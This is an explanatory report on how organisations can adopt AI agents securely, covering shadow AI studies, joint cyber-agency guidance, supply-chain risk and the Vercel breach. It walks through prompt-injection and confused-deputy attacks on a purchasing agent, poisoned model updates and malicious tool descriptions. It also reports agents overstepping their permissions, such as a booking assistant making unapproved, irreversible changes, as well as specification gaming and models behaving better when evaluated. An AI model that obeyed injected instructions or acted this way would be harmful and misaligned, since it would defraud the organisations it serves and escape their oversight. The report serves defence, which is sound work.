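# Guidance, standards and coordination for the secure adoption of advanced AI by organisations

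## What does it mean for an organisation to adopt advanced AI securely?

Secure adoption of advanced AI means introducing AI systems into an organisation's work without giving attackers a new way in or letting the systems' mistakes do serious harm. An adopting organisation is any company, public body or charity that uses an AI system in its own work, usually one it did not build. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the products built on them. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the firms that train such models. Most of these products are built around a large language model, a program that has learned to interpret and produce language from enormous amounts of text. The same model can draft a letter, write computer code or search a contract for a missing clause, so an organisation cannot list in advance everything its staff will use it for.

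Estimates of how many organisations use AI vary widely. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees reported using at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. Only 18% used large language models; the rest used only other kinds of AI, such as image generation and older forms of machine learning. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and put the figure at 69% of firms. Part of the gap arises because executives, who see the whole firm, report more AI use than surveys of workers or of single business functions find.

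Figures for agents, the AI systems that act as well as write, are older and thinner. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agents, which works out at roughly one business in ninety. Agents have improved so much since then that the true share is very likely higher now. Security has not kept up even with the simpler tools. In late 2025, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of that group had any security practices for its risks. (The group includes firms that were merely thinking about AI, so the share among actual users is probably somewhat better.)

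### How an AI agent is put together

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and takes actions through software tools without a person approving each step. An agent that makes a bad decision can therefore send an email or complete a payment before anyone has checked it, whereas an ordinary chatbot only displays its answer and leaves a person to act on it.

The fullest official description of the parts comes from the cyber agencies of Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. A cyber agency is the national body that advises on cyber threats and responds to them. In May 2026 the five countries' agencies jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, and one of their scenarios, an agent that handles an organisation's purchasing, serves well to show how the pieces fit:

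- The **model** interprets the request ("renew the cleaning contract") and chooses the next step.
- The **tools** are the programs the model can operate, here email and the finance system.
- The **data sources** supply material from outside the model, such as the contract archive or a web search.
- The **memory** keeps a record of earlier steps and earlier jobs.
- The **permissions**, which security specialists also call privileges, settle what the agent may do with each tool: read a contract or alter it, propose a payment or approve it.

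These parts work in a loop. The model picks an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result as further text, which the model uses to pick the next action. The loop runs until the model marks the job as done. Some agents also start other agents and assign them parts of the work.

The loop is vulnerable because the owner's instructions and material from the outside world both reach the model as text, and the model can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this by hiding instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system carries them out. For example, a criminal sends a phishing email containing a hidden command, and an agent that monitors the inbox obeys it and downloads malware, without any member of staff having to click on anything.

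Least privilege, a classic protection older than AI, is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. A calendar bot that arranges meetings for one manager needs access only to that manager's diary. If it can open everyone's, a successful prompt injection exposes them all. Least privilege doesn't stop the model from being fooled, but it limits what a fooled model can do, which is often the more realistic aim.

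### Three problems that go by the name of AI security

People use "AI security" to mean at least three different concerns, and much confusion comes from reading advice on one as advice on another.

One part of adopting advanced AI securely is protecting the AI systems that the organisation uses from attack. Such attacks include prompt injection and theft of the secret keys an agent uses to prove its identity to other software. In the purchasing scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and gains the agent's broad access to finance, email and contracts, which lets him alter contracts and approve payments. Because he acts under the agent's identity, the audit logs look normal and the organisation is slow to notice.

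Secure adoption also means limiting the harm when an AI system misbehaves with no attacker involved. The agencies give the example of an agent told to keep a computer system running for as much of the time as possible, which might switch off security updates because they require a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent meets its target in a way that defeats the target's purpose. There is some evidence that capable models overstep in practice. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Those models were being tested, not doing office work, so the episodes do not show how often an ordinary business agent would do anything similar.

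These two problems are the main subject here, and they are hard to separate in practice. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company has an agent that installs software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch on every machine and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. One could describe this as an attack or as a failure of judgement by the agent. Either way, the remedy is to deny the agent permission to delete logs, which it does not need for installing patches.

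The remaining problem is defending against attackers who use AI, which every organisation with a computer network must do, even if it has never bought an AI product. On 24 November 2026, three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) attributed the incidents to "agentic offensive frameworks", software packages that steer a language model through an attack. Their makers intended them for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to find the gaps. Criminals now pair them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The officials stressed that none of the weaknesses under attack was new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. But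 the attacks had become faster, because the frameworks search exhaustively, learn at once from failed attempts and cost little to run. A forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

A case from the security firm CrowdStrike, reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), illustrates how quickly an AI agent can carry out an attack. An attacker pointed an agent at a healthcare organisation in Argentina with only rudimentary instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a decades-old type of mistake that lets outsiders send their own commands to a database through a web form.

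The NCSC officials concluded that good conventional security would prevent nearly everything they had seen, and that the attacks are noisy enough for defenders to detect. That seems right for the attacks in question, but the agency's evidence comes from incidents that organisations noticed and reported, and people are more likely to notice noisy attacks. The officials also warned that later frameworks might favour stealth.

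Attackers' use of AI pushes organisations to adopt AI for their own defence. In July 2026 the NCSC set out a vision, described by the Scottish technology publication Futurescot, of "red" agents that look for a system's weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain intrusions at machine speed. A blue agent needs sweeping permissions, for instance to cut computers off from the network, so an organisation that installs one acquires a powerful new system that could be hijacked or misfire. The NCSC does not treat the technology as ready for free use. The summary of its *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) says that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can, but that they can do much to prepare.

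### Who controls what

Suppose the purchasing agent pays a fraudulent invoice because of an instruction hidden in the attachment. The developer, the vendor and the adopting organisation may share responsibility. The developer, which trained the model, might have made it better at ignoring commands in outside documents. The vendor, which sold the product built on the model, might have made the product ask for a person's confirmation before any payment to a new account. The adopting organisation gave the agent the power to approve payments. One firm can be both developer and vendor, but the roles are still different. The developer shapes how the model behaves, the vendor decides which safeguards and settings the product has, and the adopting organisation chooses what to connect the product to and how closely to watch it.

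Few adopting organisations have much say over the first two. The ONS found that UK industries most commonly adopt AI through free or bought-in software. Such customers cannot retrain the model, often cannot examine it, and can review only the records of the agent's actions that the product keeps. When the vendor updates the model, the agent may behave differently from how it did in earlier tests, even though the customer has changed nothing.

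An organisation that buys AI from a vendor also depends on the vendor's suppliers. *SoK*, a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and run an AI system, from training data and model files to cloud providers and update channels. It focuses on critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as power, water, banking and hospitals. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity grid operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant to help diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts a model update, or a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired employee accepts it. The response is slow, partly because nobody has settled which tasks fall to the vendor and which to the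 grid operator. Each step in this invented scenario is ordinary. Thapa and colleagues also point out that many otherwise unconnected organisations may rely on the same supplier, so a single compromise can reach all of them at once.

An adopting organisation cannot by itself secure what its vendor controls, but it can still contain the damage. In what Thapa and colleagues call bounded deployment, the operator restricts the system's permissions and connections, requires human approval at certain points and keeps a way to undo what the system has done. The operator can do all of this without seeing inside the model. The organisation can also ask the vendor for assurance, meaning checkable evidence that a system is secured and used as claimed.

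Few firms ask suppliers such questions about cyber security of any kind. DSIT found that 15% of UK businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers and 6% looked at the wider supply chain. Among large businesses, 48% reviewed immediate suppliers, which is unsurprising because a multinational bank can make a vendor answer a questionnaire, while a dental practice mostly has to accept the standard terms. An organisation also cannot limit a system, or ask questions about it, if it does not know the system is in use. This is the difficulty with shadow AI, which is staff use of AI that the organisation has not approved or assessed.

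### Guidance, standards, certification, law and coordination

All this leaves a lot for others to supply, and they supply it in forms that serve quite different purposes. The differences are easier to see by following one control (a single specific safeguard), such as logging every action an agent takes.

Guidance is published advice that an organisation is free to ignore. A cyber agency can use it to explain why logs matter for AI agents and what a sensible log would contain, and can revise it when attackers change their methods. But people can disagree about whether a company has followed advice such as "keep adequate logs". A standard leaves less room for disagreement because it is an agreed specification, issued by a recognised body, that somebody can check a product or an organisation against. It might state which events the log must record and how long the organisation must keep the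 records.

Writing a standard does not get anyone to check. Certification does, because an assessor compares the organisation or product with the requirements and issues a certificate if it passes. The main beneficiary is a customer who lacks the skill or the access to inspect a vendor directly. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies basic security controls in five areas, shows how far the certificate and the underlying practice can diverge. In the DSIT survey 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas, while 5% held the certificate. Most of the firms that say they do the work, in other words, have nothing to show a customer who asks. (They may also be overrating themselves, which is a reason for having assessors.)

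Law is the only one of these instruments that can compel an unwilling organisation to act. A legislature can require hospitals or power companies to keep logs and can let a regulator fine those that don't. But legislation takes time to pass and amend, so lawmakers tend to write general duties and leave the technical detail to standards and guidance. A large customer can apply some of the same pressure on a smaller scale by making certification a condition of its contracts.

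Coordination addresses problems that rules for individual organisations cannot. If attackers find a way to hijack a widely sold agent, the evidence may be in the first victim's logs, but other potential targets need a warning and the vendor needs to fix the product. Many sectors already share such warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), usually run by the sector's own firms. Governments coordinate too, as the five countries did when their agencies jointly wrote a single document on agents.

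A control overlay is a set of controls selected from an existing catalogue and adapted for one kind of system, so that an organisation with an established security programme can extend it to agents without starting again. A crosswalk is a table showing which requirements of one framework match those of another, so that a company that answers to several authorities doesn't have to prove the same thing several times. Both need requirements precise enough to adapt or compare, and these are still scarce for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate document lists immature standards and gaps in security tools among the factors that make agents riskier.

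## What goes wrong when organisations adopt AI without clear guidance?

Staff tend to start using AI before their employer has decided whether to allow it. This is known as shadow AI, and it is the most common failure. Most writing on the subject consists of vendor surveys and general argument. One exception is *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 32 people at 27 Australian organisations that run essential services: ten in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications. The interviews took place between December 2025 and April 2026. The researchers work at CSIRO and received a grant for the project from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

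Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common. One interviewee guessed that 80 or 90% of staff used it. The users included office workers, developers, managers and system administrators, whose accounts have far more access than an ordinary employee's. The other organisation had seen no shadow AI and credited its early and comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. This supports blocking, but less strongly than it appears to, because an employer that blocks ChatGPT on the office network still can't see what staff type into their own phones.

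No interviewee reported unsanctioned agents. Interviewees described people typing questions into a chatbot and reading the answers, which limits the harm because a person still has to act on them. But employees could build an agent without senior staff knowing. One interviewee said that colleagues were building their own AI systems for searching internal documents, and that management found out only when the builders wanted to share them. Agents have also become considerably more capable since the interviews ended.

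The interviews are better evidence of how shadow AI arises than of how common it is. Most interviewees were executives or senior managers, who may not see what frontline staff do and have some reason to play down incidents in their own organisations. All three sectors are strictly regulated in Australia, and hospitals or banks may behave differently. CSIRO's *Have your say* invites leaders in health, banking and other sectors to complete a wider survey, which should give better numbers, although it also relies on what senior people know.

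### Why staff go around the rules

Interviewees mostly attributed shadow AI to the time it saves. Staff used public chatbots to draft reports and emails, understand dense regulation and write or fix code. The tools cost little or nothing and were already on people's phones, while the official alternative was often late or limited. One operator still had databases from the 1980s, and an employee who needs a quick analysis from such a system may well find it easier to upload a spreadsheet to a chatbot. Executives' enthusiasm also made staff feel that the practice was permitted.

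Many employees also couldn't tell where the limits were. One interviewee described people using an approved tool, on data they had permission to see, for purposes that nobody had assessed. It is hard to say whether they had broken a rule, and clearer guidance would help most in cases like this. A single page listing which kinds of information may go into which tools would settle most everyday cases. The organisations' training covered sensitive data but rarely mentioned shadow AI.

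Some of these operators work in five-year planning cycles or four-year regulatory ones, and a utility that did not foresee the need for an AI tool at the start of a cycle may struggle to pay for one midway through. Staff then use free or personal accounts instead. Guidance, standards and warning networks do little to help an operator that already knows its staff need a safe tool but has no money set aside to buy one.

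### What leaked, and what employers tried

Staff at several organisations had uploaded internal material to public AI tools, including engineering drawings, spreadsheets, regulatory submissions and internal surveys. One organisation classed an incident as a privacy breach because the shared code contained personal information. At another, data loss prevention software, which watches for sensitive material leaving the network, raised more than 1,300 alerts within a month. Many of these alerts may have been trivial, and an alert does not by itself show that data leaked. Interviewees did not think any of this was malicious and had seen no serious harm.

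Some of them concluded that the risk was small. One reasoned that there was no compliance problem because no customer data had leaked. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues object that operational information also matters in critical infrastructure, and they seem right. A drawing of a pumping station is probably more useful to a saboteur than a list of customers' addresses. They also worry that each harmless incident makes the next one easier to tolerate, so that an organisation gradually comes to accept a risk nobody decided to accept. Still, they report no case of an attacker using information leaked this way.

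Employers tried a mixture of remedies:

- A few blocked public AI tools outright, some of them only after they had supplied an approved alternative.
- More of them preferred to monitor use and talk to the staff concerned.
- Several displayed warnings about sensitive data or switched off risky features, including agents.
- Some allowed exceptions if a named person accepted the risk.
- Many bought an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, to draw staff away from the public ones.
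- Nearly all relied on training and workplace culture.

Interviewees doubted that blocking could work by itself, because people can photograph a screen or switch to a personal device, where the employer cannot see what they do. Many had more confidence in approved tools, but these did not end shadow AI, because staff had already formed habits around ChatGPT or wanted something the approved product lacked. The study contains no before-and-after measurements, so the evidence for favouring approved tools over blocking is the judgement of people who had tried one or both.

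### Three routes to lost assurance

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires operators to run a risk management programme and report cyber incidents. To do either properly, an operator must know what systems it has and what they do. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe three ways AI undermines that knowledge and call the result "assurance erosion". An organisation may comply on paper but, after something goes wrong, be unable to reconstruct which decisions AI influenced or what data it handled.

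**Staff use public tools.** Suppose an engineer pastes a fault report into a chatbot on a personal phone and copies the answer into a maintenance plan. The organisation has no record that the engineer shared the report externally or used AI to help write the plan, so if the chatbot invented a figure, nobody can trace the mistake. Interviewees suspected that colleagues did not always check such output. Guidance can help by naming a safe tool and requiring people to check and label what it produces. This works only if a safe tool exists, and people under time pressure will sometimes trust a fluent answer whatever the policy says.

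**Vendors switch on AI features inside approved products.** The security team may have assessed a product before an update added an assistant that can search and combine everything an employee can open. One interviewee complained that vendors mention such changes in small print, and another that they replace the underlying model whenever they like. Employees have always had access to more files than they would ever find or piece together themselves, but an assistant can do this for them. Another interviewee gave the example of AI analysis that could expose a colleague's pay without breaching any access rule.

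Advice to staff is nearly useless against this problem, because the staff have done nothing wrong. A standard for vendors would address the cause. It could require vendors to ship new AI features switched off and to tell customers what data those features can reach. Customers could also write these terms into their contracts, and small buyers would do better to ask for them together.

**Privileged staff build their own tools.** Administrators and developers can often install whatever they like. Some have set up retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to a language model to answer questions. A RAG system that copies restricted files into a new index can expose them to people who are not authorised to read them, and a private prototype is unlikely to keep logs. These builders are among the people most likely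 to know the rules already, so better-written guidance would probably change little. Limiting what administrators can install and offering them a quick route to approval would do more good. A standard that required an inventory of AI systems would at least give auditors a reason to look for these tools.

### What the DeepSeek block can and cannot show

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI app, was the only system that all 27 organisations blocked. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues say the organisations were following government advice. This might mean that organisations follow advice when it is clear enough.

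The government did more than advise federal bodies, however. On 4 February 2025 it ordered them to remove DeepSeek from their systems and prevent its use, as the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* records. (The PSPF is the security framework for the government's own bodies.) According to Packham (2025), in *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers*, officials gave infrastructure operators only "strong encouragement" to do the same at a briefing the next day, and ministers chose not to use their legal power to compel them.

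Some states went further with their own public bodies. The WA Government's *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) required the state's public bodies to block the app and report compliance by 19 February, and a ruling by the South Australian Government covered any organisation generally subject to a minister's direction. Thirteen of the 27 organisations in the study were in the public sector, so some of them may have blocked the app because they were ordered to.

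The private operators are the more informative part of the sample, because all ten blocked the app even though nobody is known to have compelled them. This is decent evidence that organisations will follow a request when it names one product, asks for one simple action and gives a serious reason. It helped that the request was easy to follow, since anyone who lost DeepSeek could still use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

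The case doesn't prove that operators blocked the app because of what the government said. The security firm CyberCX had recommended restricting it the week before, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, and Taiwan, Italy and Texas had already acted. Some operators would surely have blocked it anyway. A block on an office network also doesn't show what staff did at home.

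Above all, we can infer little from one ban on one app about general advice on using AI securely, which takes much more work and judgement to follow. Most useful security advice is of this more demanding kind. In June 2025 the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), part of the Department of Home Affairs, published a factsheet for Australian operators, *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Among other things, it recommended that operators give users clear guidance on what types of data they may put into an AI system. Six months later the CSIRO team began its interviews and heard about staff who did not know which tools their employer had approved. Few operators may have read the factsheet, or they may have read it and still been working on it.

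### From the office to the control room

Shadow AI in these organisations stayed mostly in office work. Thapa and colleagues, in their August 2026 review, consider what happens when AI reaches the systems that deliver electricity or water. They coded 226 sources and sorted the risks into five dimensions. Their imagined electricity grid, in which a corrupted source leads an AI assistant to recommend an unsafe switching action, involves all five:

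- **Capability emergence** covers what AI newly lets attackers and defenders do. The grid's attacker uses AI to tailor the deception to this particular operator.
- **Infiltration pathways** are the ways in through data, models and suppliers, such as a corrupted model update. Shadow AI can open another.
- **Cross-system propagation** is the spread of a failure from one system to others. The switching action puts stress on neighbouring parts of the grid, while other automated tools reuse the same false information.
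- **Control authority** concerns who really decides. The tired employee has the power to reject the recommendation, but it appears to follow procedure.
- **Response capacity** is the ability to detect, contain and recover from the failure. The operator lacks a plan for AI incidents.

A conventional analysis would label the event as data poisoning or a supply-chain attack and look for a fix to match. The framework is useful because it draws attention to the later stages, where an operator still has a chance to limit the damage even if the deception succeeds. The evidence behind it is uneven, though. Of the sources, 157 bear on capability emergence and only 23 on cross-system propagation. These figures count publications, not incidents, and Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that AI-driven cascades between sectors are hard to observe. The most frightening part of the grid story therefore has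 the least evidence behind it. (All five authors of the review also worked on the shadow AI study, so where the two agree, it is one team's view and not independent confirmation.)

Guidance could have recommended that the grid operator keep the assistant in an advisory role and rehearse working without it. A standard could have required the vendor to prove where each update came from, although an update from a verified source can still behave badly. Coordination matters most once the failure begins to spread to other organisations that use the same update. None of these measures makes a tired person sceptical of the assistant's advice, so the operator also needs equipment that blocks unsafe actions no matter who requests them.

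Thapa and colleagues also explain why sensible-sounding advice is hard to follow in a control room. Researchers usually test AI defences offline, in repeatable experiments on models they can examine. Operators have to keep the service running, often on old equipment, with a vendor's model they can't inspect. Energy and water companies can rarely take a system offline for testing. Some processes need a response in under half a second, which may leave no time for a language model to check anything. A detector that performs well in a paper may also raise so many false alarms that it causes needless shutdowns and staff learn to ignore it.

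For this reason, the review proposes that operators judge a defence by how long it takes to contain an incident from the time it starts, rather than by how accurately the defence spots attacks. That period includes the time someone needs to read the alert, work out whether it is real, find a person with authority to act and disconnect the system, so fast detection helps little if these steps take an hour.

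Much existing advice is not this detailed. For example, it recommends human oversight without specifying which evidence an operator should log, when to escalate, or how to take a suspect model out of service while keeping the power on. Clearer guidance would help, but someone has to test the procedures on real equipment first.

### A breach that began with an AI tool

In the most instructive recent incident, an intruder entered the internal systems of Vercel, a cloud company that hosts other firms' websites and applications. Vercel disclosed the intrusion on 19 April 2026, and its security bulletin traced it to Context.ai, a small outside AI tool that one Vercel employee used (Vercel, 2026). The incident did not involve anyone tricking a model.

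The employee had used the tool with a work Google account, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (2026). These connections rely on OAuth, a common way to give one application access to an account with another company without sharing the password. Anyone who breaks into the application may gain the same access. The attacker compromised Context.ai, used that access to take over the employee's Google account, and then moved through the employee's Vercel account into the company's systems.

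Once inside, the attacker read some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program needs to run, and they often include passwords and keys to other services. Vercel protected the variables that customers had marked as sensitive, but the attacker accessed unmarked ones. Vercel told customers to treat any secrets in the unmarked variables as exposed and replace them. The company later found a few more affected accounts and closed the incident on 16 October.

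It is unclear whether Vercel had approved the tool or whether this was shadow AI, but the difference would have mattered little to the attacker. An ordinary calendar app with the same access could have let the attacker in the same way, but AI assistants make the problem worse because they are most useful when they can read a person's email, files and diary.

More guidance would probably not have prevented the breach. Least privilege is old advice, and it already implies that only approved applications should connect to work accounts. A certificate for Context.ai might have reassured its customers or exposed the weakness, depending on how thoroughly the assessor checked. Coordination could clearly help other organisations, though it came too late for Vercel. On the day it disclosed the breach, Vercel published the compromised application's unique identifier so that other organisations could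 search for it, and warned that the compromise might affect hundreds of users. It also strengthened the default settings for environment variables. The new defaults may protect more customers than advice about marking secrets as sensitive, because they work even if nobody reads the advice.

### How ready are organisations?

Companies that sell security software publish many surveys of shadow AI, usually with alarming results. These results deserve caution because a firm that sells a tool for finding hidden AI benefits from a high estimate of how much there is. The samples can also be unrepresentative. For example, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues cite a poll that Okta, which sells login-management software, ran at its own roadshow in Sydney and Melbourne. People who attend a security vendor's event are not a representative sample of Australian business. Such surveys can suggest what to look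 for, but their percentages are a poor basis for policy.

A UK survey found that only 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had security practices for it. This survey is a much better source. The research company Ipsos carried it out for DSIT and the Home Office, and it covered 2,112 businesses from across the economy. Charities did about as well as businesses, at 27%. The question was broad enough that a firm with a one-paragraph policy and a firm that logs every prompt could both have answered yes, so the 24% figure, if anything, probably makes those businesses' practices look better than they are.

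Many of the same organisations lack the basic security practices that AI security depends on. DSIT found that 73% of businesses restricted administrator rights to particular users, which is a reasonable start on least privilege. But only 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, and 25% had a formal incident response plan. Businesses without any incident plan are unlikely to have one for a misbehaving AI assistant. In the previous year, 19% had given staff any cyber security training, ranging from 14% of the smallest firms to 84% of large ones.

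The survey also suggests that clearer official guidance would have a limited effect on its own. Some 44% of businesses had looked for outside information or advice on cyber security, but only 1% named the NCSC as a source. The most common source, at 27%, was an outside consultant or IT provider. For many small firms, a new document on AI agents will therefore matter only if whoever manages their IT reads it.

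## What does official guidance tell an organisation to do?

The main official text on AI agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guidance of 1 May 2026 that was the source of the purchasing agent described earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote it with the Canadian, New Zealand and UK cyber agencies and two American ones, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency. CISA (2026) summarised the advice in its release notice, telling organisations to fit agents into existing security frameworks, avoid giving them broad access, layer the defences, and keep monitoring and testing. The full document is harder to absorb because it lists a little over 100 recommended practices in no order of priority, and an appendix adds 18 things an organisation should have in place before it starts.

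### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented scenario. They begin with privilege, because an agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. This group covers stolen identities as well as access beyond what the job needs. Agents use secret keys to prove who they are to other software, and sharing one key among several agents, or never changing it, makes it easier for a thief to impersonate them. Detection software looks for unusual behaviour, so it may miss an impostor who has the right key.

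Design and configuration risks arise from how a system is put together. In the agencies' scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The company adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing what it can access. The system checks permissions only once, at start-up, and stores the result, so an attacker who takes over the component can use sensitive account functions under the old approval. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the company has not isolated them.

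Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its owner did not want, whether or not an attacker tricked it. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the incident as an example of the behaviour risks in the joint guidance. A similar shortcut could do more serious harm on a hospital's waiting list. The agencies also class deception as a behaviour risk, including the tendency of some models to behave better when they appear to be under evaluation.

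Structural risks come from connecting agents to one another and to outside tools. The Australian Signals Directorate document describes a case in which a small flaw in the coordinating software makes a group of agents replan endlessly and pass vague subtasks around until the system is overloaded. Some agents invent results, and others accept them as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, whose replies carry harmful instructions back into the system. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, so an attacker can make a malicious tool more likely to be chosen by describing it persuasively.

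The last group concerns accountability. Suppose several agents together approve a wrong payment, each having handled only part of the job. The logs are scattered, long and repetitive. Investigators cannot rely on rerunning the task, because the same request may produce a different action the next time.

The groups overlap a good deal, and the agencies do not estimate how often any of these failures happens. The groups are most useful as prompts for a team considering what could go wrong with its own system.

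### Measures from design to daily operation

The agencies arrange their recommendations by stage. At the **design** stage, developers should give every agent its own cryptographic identity, list the agent in a registry and refuse access to any unlisted agent. They should also build in points where a person can interrupt the agent, approve a step or reverse it. They should rank instructions clearly, so that text from a web page carries less weight than an order from the owner.

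During **development**, the agencies recommend red teaming and testing the agent under different conditions, such as with different tools and with or without other agents present. Developers should filter incoming material for hidden instructions and keep earlier versions of the system so they can return to one that worked. They should also restrict the agent to approved tools and prevent it from changing its own permissions.

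**Deployment** should be gradual, starting with narrow access that the organisation widens as it learns how the agent behaves. The agent should stop and ask by default when a situation is uncertain. High-risk agents should run in separate parts of the network. The agencies refer readers to separate CISA principles for industrial equipment.

In daily operation, a person should approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse. People must also decide which actions need approval, because an agent left to decide this could choose not to ask. Organisations should issue credentials for powerful actions only when needed and make them expire soon afterwards. Someone should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

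Nearly half of the list is design and development advice, mainly for the firms that build agents. About 60 practices cover deployment and operation, which the agencies address to vendors and "operators", a group that includes most adopting organisations. This division makes sense given who controls what, but a buyer who reads only the parts addressed to operators will miss important advice. For example, the buyer may have to maintain separate identities and the approved tool list, which are covered under design and development respectively.

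### The purchasing agent, step by step

The scenario about purchasing shows how these measures would work together. In the Australian Signals Directorate document, the compromise unfolds like this:

1. The organisation wants to avoid delays, so it gives the agent broad access to the finance system, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, when it installs the agent.
2. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and accept its actions without checking them.
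3. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses.
4. Through that tool, he sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent has the authority to carry them out, although he does not.
5. The agent alters contracts and approves payments, and no alarm sounds.
6. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so the organisation is slow to notice.

Security specialists call the fourth step a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without authority gets a trusted program to use its authority for them. For example, if the minor tool looks up suppliers' addresses, the attacker could change its replies to include, along with the address, an instruction to update the supplier's bank details and pay the outstanding invoice. This is a prompt injection, and the model may act on it.

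**An approved tool list** is meant to counter the third step. The agencies recommend that agents use only listed versions of listed tools, and that someone verify them regularly. This would keep out a malicious tool with a name similar to a real one. It would be less effective against the attack in the scenario, because the address tool was already part of the workflow and presumably on the list. Only a fresh check of the altered version would have caught the attack. The main drawback is the labour of examining every new tool and update, while staff wait for features they want. A slow review can also leave an old version running with a known flaw.

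**A separate identity for each agent** limits the access an attacker gains between the third and fourth steps. If the address tool has its own identity and keys, an attacker who takes it over cannot log in to the finance system as the purchasing agent. He can still ask the purchasing agent to act for him, so separate identities alone do not solve the confused deputy problem. They do let defenders shut off one agent without stopping the others. A company that already manages staff accounts centrally can add agents fairly cheaply, but it must remember to remove them, which many companies struggle to do even for employees who have left.

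**Permission checks at every call** deal with the stale approvals from the first step. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, a central service decides whether to allow it. If the service checks only whether the purchasing agent may approve payments, the fraud succeeds, because the agent has that permission. To stop it, the service would have to check who made the original request, whether the payment matches a real order, and whether it goes to the account on file. Each check adds a short delay, which becomes noticeable when a job involves hundreds of calls, and if the central service fails, every agent stops. Writing these rules and keeping them up to date is probably the larger burden.

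**Human approval for payments** is the most dependable way to stop the fifth step, but also the most expensive. If the agent prepares 200 payments a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one, the checks take ten hours a day. That is more than a full-time job and removes much of the reason for having the agent. If a person checks only payments to new or changed bank accounts, and these are one in twenty, the work falls to half an hour. This narrower rule would still catch most thieves, who need to redirect the money to an account of their own. Approval works only if the approver compares the details with an independent record, because the agent's summary of a fraudulent payment will look reasonable. The organisation would also need a similar rule for changes to contracts.

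**Logs the agent cannot write to** are of limited help with the sixth step. They prevent a hijacked agent from deleting the evidence, but nobody tampered with the logs in the scenario. The logs were accurate and looked normal because a trusted agent had approved the payments. Investigators would need a record of what the agent had read just before it acted. The agencies recommend logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, but storing these records costs money, and someone has to read them.

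The simplest protection for a purchasing agent is to let it prepare payments but not approve them. This is another application of least privilege, and it removes most of the danger without any new technology. On its own, it protects an organisation better than an elaborate monitoring system would if the agent could still pay anyone.

### AI security as ordinary security

One of the agencies' two central positions is that organisations should manage AI security as part of the cyber security they already practise. AI systems are software that runs on ordinary computers and communicates over ordinary networks, so most of the threats to them are familiar. In practice, the existing security team looks after agents, and an agent that misbehaves is handled through the same incident process as a stolen laptop.

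The purchasing example supports this, since all five measures are older than AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, takes a similar view in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). It says that organisations deploying agents can use established controls such as least privilege, while developers still have work to do on prompt injection. The forum's members have an obvious interest in how this work is divided, but the division seems reasonable.

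This position has limits, and the agencies admit that rules designed for people do not always transfer to agents. A yearly review of access rights is tolerable for employees, who change jobs slowly, but an agent can start several other agents in an afternoon and pass permissions to each. The position also depends on having a working security programme to extend, and many UK businesses lack even an incident plan.

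### What counts as a low-risk task?

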